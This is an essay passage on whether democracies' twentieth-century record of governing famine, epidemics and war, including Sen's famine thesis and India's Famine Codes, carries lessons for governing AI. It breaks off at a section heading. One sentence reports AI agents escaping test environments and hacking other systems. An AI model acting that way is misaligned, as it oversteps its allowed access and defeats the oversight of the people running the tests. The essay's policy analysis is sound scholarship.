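# War, disease and famine: how twentieth-century democracies governed them, and whether the lessons apply to AI

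## The argument from twentieth-century history, and how to test it

War, epidemic disease and famine killed well over a hundred million people in the twentieth century. In the same period, governments that faced elections and a critical press built institutions to deal with all three, including relief rules, public health services, research agencies, safety regulators and treaties with their rivals. Some historians and policy writers take this record as evidence that societies can also govern artificial intelligence (AI). Others think the comparison is misleading. They disagree partly about what happened and partly about how far lessons from one kind of problem apply to another.

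The argument runs in three steps:

1. War, epidemic and famine once looked ungovernable. They had many causes, they crossed borders, and they moved faster than officials could follow.
2. Democracies built institutions that reduced or contained them.
3. So complexity alone does not put a problem beyond government, and it does not put AI beyond government either.

The conclusion rebuts the claim that AI is too complicated to govern, but it does not show that anyone will govern AI well or soon enough. People who cite the record often go from "this can be done" to "this will get done" without noticing that the second claim needs far more evidence.

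### The three threats, and AI now

In the second step, a democracy is a state with competitive elections, a legal opposition and a press free to criticise the government. Britain between the wars met that standard and British India did not, although Parliament in London was responsible for both. Mobilisation means a government redirecting people, money and industry to meet one threat, which need not be a war.

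Famine, a narrower term than hunger, is a sudden collapse in some groups' access to food that raises death rates. In *Homo Deus*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari (2017) illustrates the difference with France. About 2.8 million French people, 15 per cent of the population, starved to death between 1692 and 1694. In modern France, some 6 million people are unsure of their next meal, but they do not starve.

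Estimates of the century's death tolls are rough, and Harari's are not always reliable. He gives 50 to 100 million dead for the influenza pandemic that began in 1918, but some later estimates are far lower. His 40 million for the First World War seems to include the wounded, since most historians put the deaths at 15 to 22 million. The Second World War killed perhaps 60 to 80 million people. Famine during China's Great Leap Forward, around 1960, killed tens of millions. Smallpox still killed 2 million people in 1967, and a worldwide vaccination campaign wiped it out within about a decade.

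By the time Harari wrote, all three threats had shrunk. War killed about 120,000 of the 56 million people who died in 2012, and famine and malnutrition together killed about a million people in 2010. The threats have been contained, but with relapses. After he wrote, COVID-19 caused roughly 15 million excess deaths (deaths above the number expected without the pandemic) in 2020 and 2021, and Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

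A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. In December 2026 such models work as agents. Given a goal, they plan, use software tools and keep working with little supervision. They often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or longer, and they have helped mathematicians settle famous open problems. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture about prime numbers that had stood since 1859. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Frontier models also write most of the code at the leading companies that build them and do a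 growing share of the research there. More than a billion people use AI of some kind, and the leading companies have stronger models that they have not released. Developers still lack dependable methods for making these systems do what the developers intend, or for detecting when they don't.

### Who makes the argument, and who objects

Harari supplies the first step and about half of the second. He argues that people stopped treating famine, plague and war as acts of God and began treating them as manageable challenges. His evidence is partly the falling death toll and partly that people hold inquiries after failures, which they would not do if they thought no one could have prevented them. For example, a report criticising the World Health Organization came out in October 2014, while Ebola was still spreading through West Africa.

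But he describes humankind in general. He credits economic growth, medicine, world trade and, for the peace between great powers, nuclear weapons. He does not claim that democracies were responsible, and he names China as the most notable escape from famine. The argument's most famous source therefore gives its middle step much less support than people tend to assume.

Harari also gives a reason why the record might not carry over to AI. Speaking about the book at the Carnegie Council, a New York institute for ethics in international affairs, he pointed out that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union also built hospitals, schools and sewers, because they needed millions of healthy people as soldiers and factory workers. If machines take over those jobs, a government loses that motive to look after its population. This is a more serious objection than "AI is different" because it rests on a condition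 behind the old successes that AI itself may remove.

Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser give the simplest version of the hopeful case in *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, where they write that innovations are "made by people, and so they can be governed by people". This argument is weak, because people also make wars and financial crises and often fail to control them. The paper's three historical cases are more informative, because two of them went badly. Secrecy rules for American nuclear research were sensible in wartime but grew into a system that officials used to silence critics. The polygraph, or lie detector, mostly escaped control. American courts limited its use in criminal trials from the 1920s on, but employers adopted it freely, and by 1983 a congressional research office estimated that Americans outside the federal government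 took more than a million polygraph tests a year in connection with hiring. Aidinoff and Kaiser conclude that it is never enough for experts to police themselves. That conclusion is more useful than their general claim that people can govern technology, because it addresses how to do so.

Verity Harding, a former head of policy at Google DeepMind, argues from three other cases in her book *AI Needs You* (2024): the space race, in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and the early internet. She thinks they show that democratic societies can steer a new technology through political leadership, patient consensus-building and wide participation. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, accepts her call for participation but calls her examples "curious". Private interests now drive space exploration. The internet's open, decentralised governance also allowed surveillance tools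 to spread. IVF had an unusually clear purpose, which made limits easier to agree on. British law banned experiments on embryos more than fourteen days after fertilisation, a limit that is easy to check. The essay suggests that better examples would have been weapons of mass destruction, which have stayed largely unused and in the hands of states, or water supply and electricity grids.

The sceptical side of the debate goes back at least to 2013. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies risks from advanced AI, asked whether the world's elites would handle the creation of human-level AI "just fine". He set out a hopeful argument in three steps, crediting its structure to the researcher Carl Shulman: visible signals will probably come before powerful AI; leaders who see them are likely to take safety measures, as they did over asteroids;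 and if they take measures, things will go well. But Muehlhauser put the chance of no visible signals above 10 per cent. He also thought that elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning, citing examples such as climate change, the Iraq War and the 2008 financial crisis, and he expected any measures they did take to fall short. In the follow-up post *Elites and AI*, he answered his question "probably not".

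Thirteen years later, the signals have come in large numbers. The remaining dispute is over whether leaders act on them and whether their measures are any good, and history can help with both questions. The economic historian Adam Tooze objects, separately, to using the war economy as a model.

### How to test an analogy

A bad analogy can be as convincing as a good one. Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024), in *Learning From Yesterday, Today*, ran three experiments with 4,444 Americans in total and found that historical analogies raised people's confidence in their leaders' foreign policy decisions. So when a politician says that AI needs its own Manhattan Project (the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb), the audience's agreement is not evidence that the comparison holds.

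In *Analogies at War* (1992), the international relations scholar Yuen Foong Khong examined how American officials decided to fight in Vietnam in 1965, testing whether leaders use analogies only to justify decisions they have already made. He found that the officials also used analogies to reach their decision. Comparisons with Korea or Munich helped them define the situation, what was at stake and what to do, and then judge whether an option would work, whether it was right and what dangers it carried. A wrong comparison can therefore harm the decision itself.

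The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* argues that the logic of historical analogy is itself flawed, because it assumes that two cases share the factors that determined the outcome and that their differences do not matter. Suppose an old case had features A, B and C and ended well, and a new case has only A and B. If C caused the good outcome, the resemblance is no reason to expect the new case to end well.

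The standard remedy comes from Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught officials at Harvard how to use history and published their method in *Thinking in Time* in 1986. According to *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024), the user first separates what is known about the present situation from what is unclear and what is presumed, then lists similarities and differences between the present case and the past one. May's rule of thumb was to list at least three of each.

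Their treatment of Korea shows why the lists are useful even when a decision is right, since a bad analogy behind it can cause trouble in the next decision. According to The New York Review of Books, Neustadt and May supported President Truman's initial decision to send troops to South Korea in June 1950, but still faulted him for drawing false analogies. Truman had the 1930s in mind, when the democracies had let Japan, Italy and Germany take territory unopposed. That comparison gave him a reason to resist but no guidance on where to stop. United Nations forces went on into North Korea that autumn, and China entered the war.

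Writing on AI and nuclear technology easily satisfies May's rule. Sophia Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 works that draw on the nuclear past for lessons about AI. They cover the early years of a new technology, strategy between rival states, international institutions and domestic safety rules. They list similarities between the two technologies, which both came out of scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, matter to the balance of power, and could do enormous harm. They also list differences. AI is software, it changes faster, private companies lead it, outsiders find it harder to inspect, and it lacks the kind of agreement about its dangers that many of the works describe after Hiroshima.

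Both lists are reasonable, but we can't settle anything with them without knowing which items matter. Hatz argues that the comparison is useful even if the likeness isn't close. It provides vocabulary, such as the language of deterrence. It also provides warnings. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, so a developer should not postpone safety research in the belief that secrecy will leave time for it at the end. And it makes bold proposals easier to consider, because statesmen in the 1940s seriously discussed handing atomic energy to an international body.

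This is a fair defence of reading nuclear history, but it does not help the argument from the democratic record, which needs more than vocabulary and warnings. That argument claims *transfer*, meaning that a lesson from one case holds in another because the conditions that made it work are present in both. In choosing the 43 works, Hatz left out those that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case or theory, and those that made no recommendations for AI. These criteria are sensible for a review of lessons, but they select for people who already found the comparison worth making, so the sample cannot establish that the analogy is generally useful.

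Any historical case has two further problems. Nobody can rerun 1945 without the bomb or with a different president, and we can only study outcomes that left someone alive to study them. In 2013, one reader replying to Muehlhauser was encouraged that only two nuclear weapons had ever been detonated in war, out of more than ten thousand built. Another pointed out that some of the worse outcomes would have left nobody to make that observation. The participants did not agree on how much this matters (most nuclear wars would have left plenty of survivors), but it is a reason to look at near misses as well as successes.

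The historical case can also be misread. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, objects to the popular story that the shock of Hiroshima persuaded world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several of the people involved thought they could not stop it, and the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade to build. States adopted the controls they could agree on, not the most foolproof ones on offer. Critics of the analogy with AI make a similar mistake when they say that peaceful and dangerous uses can be cleanly separated for nuclear technology but not for AI. Röhrlich notes that most crises over nuclear proliferation were arguments about where that line ran.

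### Conditions before subjects

Whether a lesson transfers depends on how similar the conditions are. Similarity of subject, such as whether AI is as frightening as the bomb, matters very little. Control of nuclear materials, for example, depends on an ingredient that is physical, scarce and possible to detect. For AI, the best candidate is the advanced chips on which companies train their models. Few firms can make them, and they sit in buildings. But they do not give off radiation, so inspectors would have a harder time finding hidden ones, and a trained model, unlike uranium, is a file that a thief can copy. Several of the works in Hatz's review make these points. The method therefore transfers in part.

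The same reasoning also implies that a dull-looking case can be a better guide than a dramatic one. Droughts in colonial India look nothing like data centres, but if officials there coped better because they had written down beforehand which signs would trigger which actions, the relevant question for AI is whether it produces signs that someone can measure early enough.

Michael Vermeer's study for the research institute RAND, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), comes close to this approach. Vermeer compared the governance of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering by asking how many resources a newcomer needs, whether there are physical assets to control, how serious the risks are, whether people agree about them, and whether public or private bodies are better placed to govern. Which model fits AI depends on the kind of AI.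 Systems that are dangerous, expensive and tied to hardware that someone can monitor may suit a broad international structure like the nuclear one. Systems with minimal risks may suit the looser arrangements of the internet. For AI that is easy to get and still very dangerous, Vermeer points to genetic engineering as a model, and advises caution about copying what governments did with encryption.

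The sorting is useful, but a model can change category quickly. A frontier model takes enormous resources to train. If its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, anyone with adequate hardware can run it. The model then moves from the expensive category to the accessible one within hours, and the rules that fitted it before may no longer fit.

### Five questions, and one case

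The way to check the argument, then, is to take the record apart and put the same questions to each mechanism in it:

1. What did the mechanism need in order to work?
2. How did it run, in practice?
3. What came out, compared with what would probably have happened otherwise?
4. Where did it break?
5. Does AI supply what it needed?

The third question is the hardest. Governments do not run controlled trials of famine relief, so the best evidence usually comes from natural experiments, which compare places or periods that happened to differ. The fourth matters because we cannot predict outcomes from a history that leaves out the failures. One such failure was the American swine flu programme of 1976, which vaccinated people against a pandemic that never came.

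The control of recombinant DNA in the 1970s is a compact example that began with a fear of disease. Biologists had learned to splice genes from different organisms, and some worried that bacteria carrying genes for drug resistance or cancer might escape from a laboratory. The history comes from Aidinoff and Kaiser's essay for Issues in Science and Technology, but this report goes further than they do by applying the five questions to it.

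Control of this research depended on four conditions. The work was done in laboratories at known addresses, many of them in cities. Much of the money came from one funder, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which could attach conditions to it. The scientists knew one another and were willing to pause their work. Local governments could forbid the research within their boundaries.

A group around Paul Berg of Stanford published an open letter asking colleagues to pause the riskier experiments, and most of them did. In February 1975 a meeting at Asilomar in California, attended almost entirely by life scientists, proposed a way of rating risks and containing them. In June 1976 the NIH turned those proposals into guidelines for the researchers it funded. Accounts usually end there, but on the evening of the NIH announcement the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT,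 opened a public hearing. A local review board then held public meetings twice a week throughout the autumn, where the scientists explained their plans to non-scientists. The experiments faced a possible complete ban if the board could not produce rules that the city council would pass.

In February 1977 the Cambridge council adopted an ordinance stricter than the federal guidelines, with regular inspections and a biohazards committee. Research continued, and the city became one of the world's centres of biotechnology. The epidemic that people feared did not happen, but this is weaker evidence for the rules than it seems, because the experiments turned out to be less dangerous than Berg's group had supposed and the rules may have had little to prevent. The case shows that an industry can thrive under public rules, but not that such rules would have contained a hazard that was real and large.

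The NIH guidelines fell short because they bound only those who took NIH money. A private company could ignore them unless a city or state intervened. Some cities did, each with its own debate, so protection depended on where a laboratory was.

*Does AI supply the conditions?* Funders have mostly lost their leverage. Industry released all but three of the dozens of significant AI models that Stanford's AI Index tracked in 2022, according to *Silicon Sovereigns*, and a company spending its own money has no grant to lose. A voluntary pause is also harder among firms competing for customers than among professors who can publish a year later. Local leverage survives in a reduced form. Data centres need land, water and a great deal of electricity, so public authorities control things that developers want. But a town that refuses a data centre stops only that building, because the developer can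 train the same model in another state or country and still sell it to the town's residents.

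## Elections and a free press as a warning system

The best-known argument that democracy protects people from disaster is about famine. The Indian economist Amartya Sen has held since the early 1980s that governments facing elections and a critical press do not let famines happen. In *Democracy as a Universal Value*, Sen (1999) states that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press.

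Sen's main comparison is between India and China. India had famines under British rule until 1943, four years before independence. By his count it has had none since, although it stayed poor and its harvests kept failing. China was in many ways doing better economically, yet nearly 30 million people died there in the famine of 1958 to 1961 (other estimates are as low as 16.5 million). The government kept the policies that caused the famine in place for three years, and China had no opposition parties or free newspapers to attack them.

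The argument is that reporters find out where people are going hungry and tell ministers, the opposition and the public, and that a government that knows about a famine and does nothing can then expect to be voted out.

A country can lack either elections or a free press. Reflecting on the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong complained that without democracy "you have no understanding of what is happening down below". *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen, 2003) quotes him and also gives an example of a press that helped without elections. Nigeria was under military rule during the drought of 1973, but its newspapers reported the hunger in the north and helped to bring relief there. A free press can also raise false alarms. Senegal once had to return food aid and apologise to donors because exaggerated local reports had convinced its government that a famine was coming.

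That story comes from *Sen on famines and democracy* (Daniel, 2005), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber. The post also explains why political pressure can be enough. Famine relief is cheap, and the method is well known. If a famine threatens the poorest tenth of the population, their normal consumption may be only 3 per cent of national income. People can starve after losing only part of their consumption, so a government might make up the loss by redirecting about 1.5 per cent of national income. Famine victims have usually lost the income with which they bought food, and a government can replace it by paying them to work on roads or dams. Because politicians can generally stop a famine if they want to, their motivation matters a great deal.

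### A model of the politician's choice

Sen writes that a democratic government "cannot help but" make the effort. In *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness*, the economists Besley and Burgess treat that effort as dependent on the politician's motives. In their model, a minority of citizens are vulnerable to shocks such as drought, and a shock hits some of them in any term of office. The politician in power can work to help them, at some personal sacrifice. Altruistic politicians always do all they can, selfish ones never do anything, and opportunists help only if it improves their chance of re-election.

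Vulnerable citizens cannot tell which type of politician they have, but they may learn from their own experience or from a newspaper that the incumbent made an effort. If they do, they can rule out the selfish type, and they vote for the incumbent. Vulnerable citizens who learn nothing do not vote. Everyone else votes on ideology, in numbers that nobody can fully predict.

An opportunist therefore raises his or her effort until a little more would cost as much as it gained in expected votes. The best level of effort, *e\**, satisfies this first-order condition:

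$$\frac{\gamma\sigma}{2(b-a)(1-\gamma)}\Big[\beta\,p_e(e^*,m)+(1-\beta)\,q_e(e^*,m)\Big]\Omega=1$$

The left side is the electoral value of one more unit of effort, and the 1 on the right is its cost. The symbols mean:

- *γ*: the vulnerable share of the population, which is less than half.
- *σ*: turnout among vulnerable voters.
- *β*: the share of the vulnerable whom the shock has hit this time.
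- *m*: how active the media are.
- *p* and *q*: the fractions who learn of the politician's effort, among the vulnerable people whom the shock hit (*p*) and those it spared (*q*). The subscript *e* marks how much each fraction rises with a little more effort.
- *b*: the share of the ideological voters whom the incumbent expects to win, which measures the incumbent's advantage.
- *a*: the lowest share of those voters whom the incumbent might win. The gap *b − a* measures how unpredictable they are.
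- *Ω*: the value to the politician of staying in office.

More active media make each unit of effort visible to more people, so effort rises with *m*. Effort also rises with turnout and with the vulnerable share of the population, because more of the people who notice it then vote.

Effort falls as the incumbent's advantage grows, but this result is less robust than the others. Besley and Burgess hold *a* fixed, so a smaller *b* also narrows the range of possible election results and makes each vote more likely to be decisive. If the whole range moved down without narrowing, *b* would have no effect on effort. The model's more robust finding about competition is that an opportunist who is certain to win or certain to lose does nothing for the vulnerable.

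### Sixteen Indian states

Besley and Burgess tested the model by comparing 16 Indian states from 1958 to 1992. Elected state governments ran relief, so voters could judge them on it. Newspaper readership ranged from an average of fewer than two copies a day per hundred people in Orissa to about 15 in Kerala.

Besley and Burgess measured each state's response by the grain it distributed through public ration shops and by its spending on disaster relief. After allowing for lasting differences between states and for changes that affected the whole country in a given year, they found that states with higher newspaper circulation responded more strongly to a shock of the same size. In a state with median circulation, a 10 per cent fall in food production was associated with a 1 per cent rise in public food distribution. In a state at the 75th percentile, the rise was 2.28 per cent. Relief spending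 after floods followed the same pattern. Whether a state was rich or poor made no detectable difference to its response.

The results for elections are more mixed. States where more people voted spent more on relief after floods, but the link between turnout and food distribution is too weak to distinguish from chance. States where parties competed more closely responded more strongly, clearly so for food and less clearly for flood relief. State governments handed out about 15 per cent more food in election years and the years before them, whether or not the harvest had failed.

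Besley and Burgess have two answers to the objection that newspaper sales could simply reflect something else, such as better schools. First, they split circulation by language. Newspapers in English and Hindi, the two languages with national reach, had no detectable effect. Papers in the other languages, such as Malayalam, Tamil and Bengali, accounted for the whole result. These papers were more likely to cover a local flood, and their readers were more likely to live near it. Better schooling should have raised sales of English and Hindi papers too, so it does not easily explain the pattern.

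Besley and Burgess's second answer uses newspaper ownership as an instrument, a factor assumed to affect relief policy only through newspaper circulation. Where political parties owned more of the titles, fewer people bought newspapers, presumably because readers trusted them less. When Besley and Burgess used only the part of circulation that ownership predicted, the estimated effect of newspapers became larger. This is persuasive if the assumption holds, but parties that buy up newspapers may also run relief differently, and no statistical test can fully exclude that.

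The effect is real but modest. The study estimates that each tonne of lost harvest brought, on average, only about 27 kilograms of extra grain through the ration shops. It measures food and money, not deaths. Its results support one link in Sen's argument, that politicians do more when voters are better informed, but they can't show that this link kept India free of famine. Wages from relief works, imports and private trade also fed people.

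### Famines that happened anyway

Bihar, a poor state in north-east India, is an awkward case for Sen, who says India prevented a famine there during the drought of 1966–67. Nine of the state's 17 districts harvested less than half their normal crop, and five of those less than 30 per cent. According to Myhrvold-Hanssen, one survey found that people in the worst-hit areas were eating about 1,450 calories a day, far below ordinary needs. Labourers there got 1,210 calories, while farmers with their own crops got 1,840. That gap fits Sen's own account of famine, in which the people who starve are those who can no longer afford food.

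The death toll is disputed. *Famine Mortality, Rational Political Inactivity, and International Food Aid* (Plümper and Neumayer, 2007) starts from the official register, which implies 1 extra death per thousand people in 1966 and 3.5 in 1967. In a population of about 50 million, that is roughly 50,000 extra deaths, then 175,000. Tim Dyson and Arup Maharatna, who studied the same records, thought them too poor to prove that the famine had killed large numbers, or to rule it out. They had more trust in the figures on infant deaths, which rose fastest in the districts where the drought was worst. Even Jean Drèze, Sen's longtime co-author, found "precious little evidence" for official boasts that nobody had starved.

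The politics of the drought are a bigger problem for the theory than the death toll. The Congress party governed both India and Bihar, but national leaders considered the state government incompetent and at first refused to accept how bad conditions were. The state government would not declare a famine before the 1967 election. It lost, and its successor declared one on 20 April. The approaching vote gave ministers a motive to hide the problem. Voters removed them, whatever their reasons, but by then people had been hungry for months. About 2.5 million tons of grain eventually reached Bihar, half of what the state had asked for, and most of it was American aid.

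Sudan is a clearer exception. It had competitive elections and a free press between 1986 and 1989, but in 1988, during a civil war, famine in the south killed an estimated 250,000 people. Southerners had little representation in the National Assembly, and the newspapers largely ignored them.

Plümper and Neumayer explain both cases with a theory in which neglecting a famine can be politically rational. Relief always costs somebody who is not hungry. If a government buys grain at home, food prices rise for other consumers. If it lets in cheap imports, farmers lose income, and if it creates jobs for the victims, taxpayers pay. A government that cares only about staying in power will do nothing when acting would lose it more support than the famine would. This is most likely when the victims are few, or when their votes do not decide national elections. In a civil war, the rest of the country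 may even approve of the neglect. No voter has to pay for foreign food aid, which may be why India's government accepted so much of it for Bihar.

Dictators face the same choice, but they can look after a small elite and ignore everyone else. A democratic government that decides to act has to help many voters, so it tends to choose measures that reach all the victims. The theory therefore predicts that famines will still kill people in democracies, but fewer than in dictatorships.

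Plümper and Neumayer tested this on 130 developing countries between 1972 and 2000. Democracies made up a little under a third of the sample and had nine of the 35 famines that killed people. The average death toll was about 43,000 in the democracies and 82,000 in the autocracies, but these averages are weak evidence because one disaster dominates each group. Sudan in 1988 accounts for about two-thirds of the deaths in democracies, and Bangladesh in 1974 for about 70 per cent of those in autocracies. The statistical models are better evidence. After allowing for income, civil war and population, more democratic countries still had fewer deaths, and food aid saved more lives there when a famine was widespread.

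Newer data show the same pattern. In the World Peace Foundation's *Famine in the Dark* (2025), Alex de Waal, a famine specialist at Tufts University, compared famines with each country's yearly score for freedom of expression, which runs from 0 to 1. Among the countries scholars have debated most, every famine at a score of 0.5 or higher killed fewer than 100,000 people, except in southern Sudan. These smaller famines include those in Malawi and Niger in the early 2000s. De Waal suggests that Malawi's government had almost no economic room to act, and that in Niger, as in Bihar, the victims mattered little politically. In a larger set of countries, he found very few famines where freedom of expression was above the regional average. Nearly all of these occurred in collapsed or incapable states or struck a targeted minority.

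De Waal considers Sen's hypothesis confirmed. His charts show a strong pattern, but they don't adjust for the tendency of freer countries to be richer and more peaceful. There is also a risk of explaining away every exception. Daniel complained in 2005 that "functioning democracy" was an elastic term, since Sen had included Zimbabwe under Robert Mugabe among his examples. He proposed instead that no government that cares about its people and controls its territory has any excuse for a famine. On this view, democracies are more likely to care, but some other governments do too. Kenya avoided famine for decades, including long periods when it was not a democracy.

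Together, the cases support a weaker claim than Sen's. Elections and a free press make famines rarer and smaller if the government can act and the victims matter to its survival.

### Why prevention goes unrewarded

Even where the mechanism works, it does not respond to every kind of suffering. Around 2003, more than half of India's children under five were malnourished. Newspapers that would have put a famine on the front page gave this little space, because it was much the same as the year before. Myhrvold-Hanssen points out that an unchanging situation is, by definition, not news.

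Disaster prevention has a similar problem. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) used American data on natural disasters, government spending and election results, and found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not for spending on preparedness. It also estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevents about 15 dollars in future damage. Politicians who spend to win votes will therefore spend far too little on preparedness. By various estimates, the federal government spends two to thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness.

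Later research suggests that voters do care about prevention, which matters for whether democracies will deal with a new danger early. Healy and Malhotra measured election results and never asked voters what they wanted, as Gilens, Mendelberg and Short point out in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024). In their own survey of 2,932 Americans in 2021, 69 per cent wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20 per cent wanted the reverse. Majorities of Republicans and of people with little trust in government also put prevention first. A second survey in 2023, when COVID-19 was less on people's minds, gave similar results.

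The same researchers described imaginary governors running for re-election. Some had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief, and others had declined to. Spending more on prevention won a governor 3.3 times as much support as spending more on relief.

People can easily favour prevention in a survey, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. Between 1990 and 2022, state legislatures put 11 measures devoted to disaster prevention before voters at general elections. Voters passed 82 per cent of them, compared with 75 per cent of legislatures' proposals overall. The sample is small, and some of these votes followed a recent disaster, when support would have been unusually high. Still, the results show that people will sometimes vote to pay for prevention.

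These findings are consistent with Healy and Malhotra's if voters are willing to reward prevention but rarely hear about it. The respondents behind these findings were told exactly what each governor had done. Real voters see relief on television after a hurricane, but hardly anyone notices the money spent on a levee that held. In Besley and Burgess's terms, politicians win no votes for effort that voters don't observe, even if voters would have approved of it.

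Living through a disaster does not seem to make people more supportive of preparing for the next one. *Ready When the Big One Comes?* (Bechtel and Mannino, 2021) reports a survey of 2,618 Americans in which those who had experienced floods, tornadoes or other disasters were no keener on preparedness than anyone else. Support was higher among patient people. It was also higher among people whom the researchers had told how much the measures cost and how well they worked, regardless of which of the two parties they supported.

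Politicians may also misjudge their voters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises research by Sarah Anderson, Rob DeLeo and Kristin Taylor, who found that voters wanted more money for both preparedness and relief, while state legislators assumed the public preferred relief. This makes the problem look more fixable than it did in 2009, because telling people what a government has done and prevented is much easier than making them more patient.

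### What AI supplies

For elections and a free press to give warning of harm from AI, people would have to see the harm and know which politician to blame, and the victims would need votes that count. All of this would have to happen while someone could still put things right.

Some harms from AI are easy to see. If a chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm, the family can talk to a reporter and a legislator can hold a hearing. The dangers that worry safety researchers most are harder to observe, because they arise inside companies, often in models the public has never used. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, as Reuters reported in December 2026. A reporter can visit a hungry village, but outsiders usually learn what an unreleased model has done only if the company, or someone who works there, tells them.

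Employees therefore do part of the job that local newspapers did in India, and a dispute at OpenAI shows how exposed they are. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI said the firings "were not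 about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders cannot settle who is right, because most of the evidence is inside the company. OpenAI has legitimate secrets, including security details that would help an attacker, and a rule against leaking them is not in itself censorship. But unlike an Indian state government, which could not dismiss the editor of an independent newspaper, an AI company employs many of the people who know most about its models and decides what they may say. The press reported the dispute, so voters know that it happened, but not whether the company concealed a danger.

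Blame is also harder to assign with AI. Indian voters knew that their state government was responsible for relief. With AI, a private company makes the product, several levels of government could regulate it, and the harm may have other causes. A graduate who can't find a first job may suspect AI, but high interest rates or a weak economy could also be responsible. Many of the people affected also live outside the company's home country. Someone in Kenya or Britain harmed by a model built in California has no vote in American elections. Their own government can restrict how the company sells the model there but has little control over how the company trains it.

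A harm that affected most users of AI would affect a great many voters, and Plümper and Neumayer's theory suggests that governments respond when victims are numerous. It also suggests that they are less likely to respond to harms that fall on small groups. Restrictions would burden investors, workers in the industry and users who like the product, so a politician might reasonably conclude that neglect was safer.

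In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Only 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. Like the support for disaster prevention that Gilens and colleagues found, this concern gives politicians an incentive to act only if voters can tell which of them have done so.

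Sen's argument assumes that voters can learn roughly what their government has done, and AI may also make that harder. *Political campaigns spent \$187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (Nieman Lab, 2026), which cites the journalism institute Poynter, covers the American midterm elections of November 2026. The spending was over 3,000 times as much as in 2024, and about 90 per cent of the advertisements came from groups affiliated with the Republican Party. Some uses were harmless, such as replacing stock footage, but others showed a candidate saying things the candidate had never said. *Political campaigns have poured \$137 million on AI-made ads* (Fortune, 2026) reports that by 11 October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and that more than 70 per cent of them did not disclose it. Fabricated videos weaken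 Sen's assumption for every issue, including AI itself.

Time is the hardest condition to meet. A famine builds up over months. Crops fail, prices rise and people sell their animals before large numbers die, so a government that ignores the first reports can still save most of those at risk when it gives in to pressure. Even Bihar's late response helped. Some harms from AI also come gradually, or in a series of similar cases, such as fraud with cloned voices, and the public can react to the early ones in time to prevent later ones. But if a company lost control of a very capable system, or a model helped someone start an epidemic, the first event that voters noticed might be the disaster itself. Protection against that kind of harm would have to come from spending on preparedness, which Healy and Malhotra found that voters did not reward.

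## Relief rules written before the crisis

Preparedness may win few votes, but a government can write relief rules in advance and spend very little until a crisis arrives. The rules set out which signs of trouble officials must look for and what they must do when they see them. The best-known example is the Famine Codes, manuals that the provinces of British India began to adopt in the 1880s.

Before the codes, famines regularly caught officials unready. *Famine Prevention in India* (Drèze, 1988) draws on the government's own reports to describe what usually happened. Officials made a survey and opened relief works only after hungry people had left their villages, crowded into towns and died along the roads. By then many were too weak to work. One large relief effort, in Bihar in 1873–74, kept people alive, but the government thought it far too expensive. The famine of 1876–78 in southern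 and western India then killed about 6.1 million people, according to the World Peace Foundation's *Historic Famines* (2025). In 1880 a Famine Commission concluded that the government could not leave relief to "individual energy and resource" and submitted a draft code for each province to adapt.

### From warning signs to wages

Even in ordinary years, the codes required village and revenue officers to report on rainfall, crops and grain prices, and to watch for signs that people were running out of money. These signs included labourers wandering in search of work, families selling their cattle or jewellery, moneylenders refusing credit, and a rise in petty theft. No single sign was reliable. The commission thought that grain rose to about three times its usual price in a very great scarcity, but it warned against trusting prices too far. In 1860–61 food had cost more in Moradabad than almost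 anywhere else in its region, although the farmers there had suffered comparatively little.

Officials therefore checked the signs by opening a few *test works*, where people could earn a very low wage for hard labour such as digging or breaking stone. If hardly anyone came, officials could wait, but if crowds came, ordinary work had probably run out, and the government could declare a famine and begin large-scale relief.

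Most of that relief was also paid work. The government promised to employ everyone who asked, on roads, canals and similar projects, at a reasonable distance from home. The cash wage was meant to buy just enough food to live on. Officials could not investigate millions of claims, so they wanted a "self-acting test", a condition that only people in real need would accept. Making people travel far for relief, or live in a poorhouse to get it, failed because many stayed at home until they were too weak to recover. Serving only cooked food, which many Hindus would not take from other castes, was hard to organise for large numbers. Hard labour at a low wage worked better, and officials could adjust the wage as conditions changed. Officials looked into each case among the much smaller group who could not work, and gave them free food or money.

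### Why wages draw food into a district

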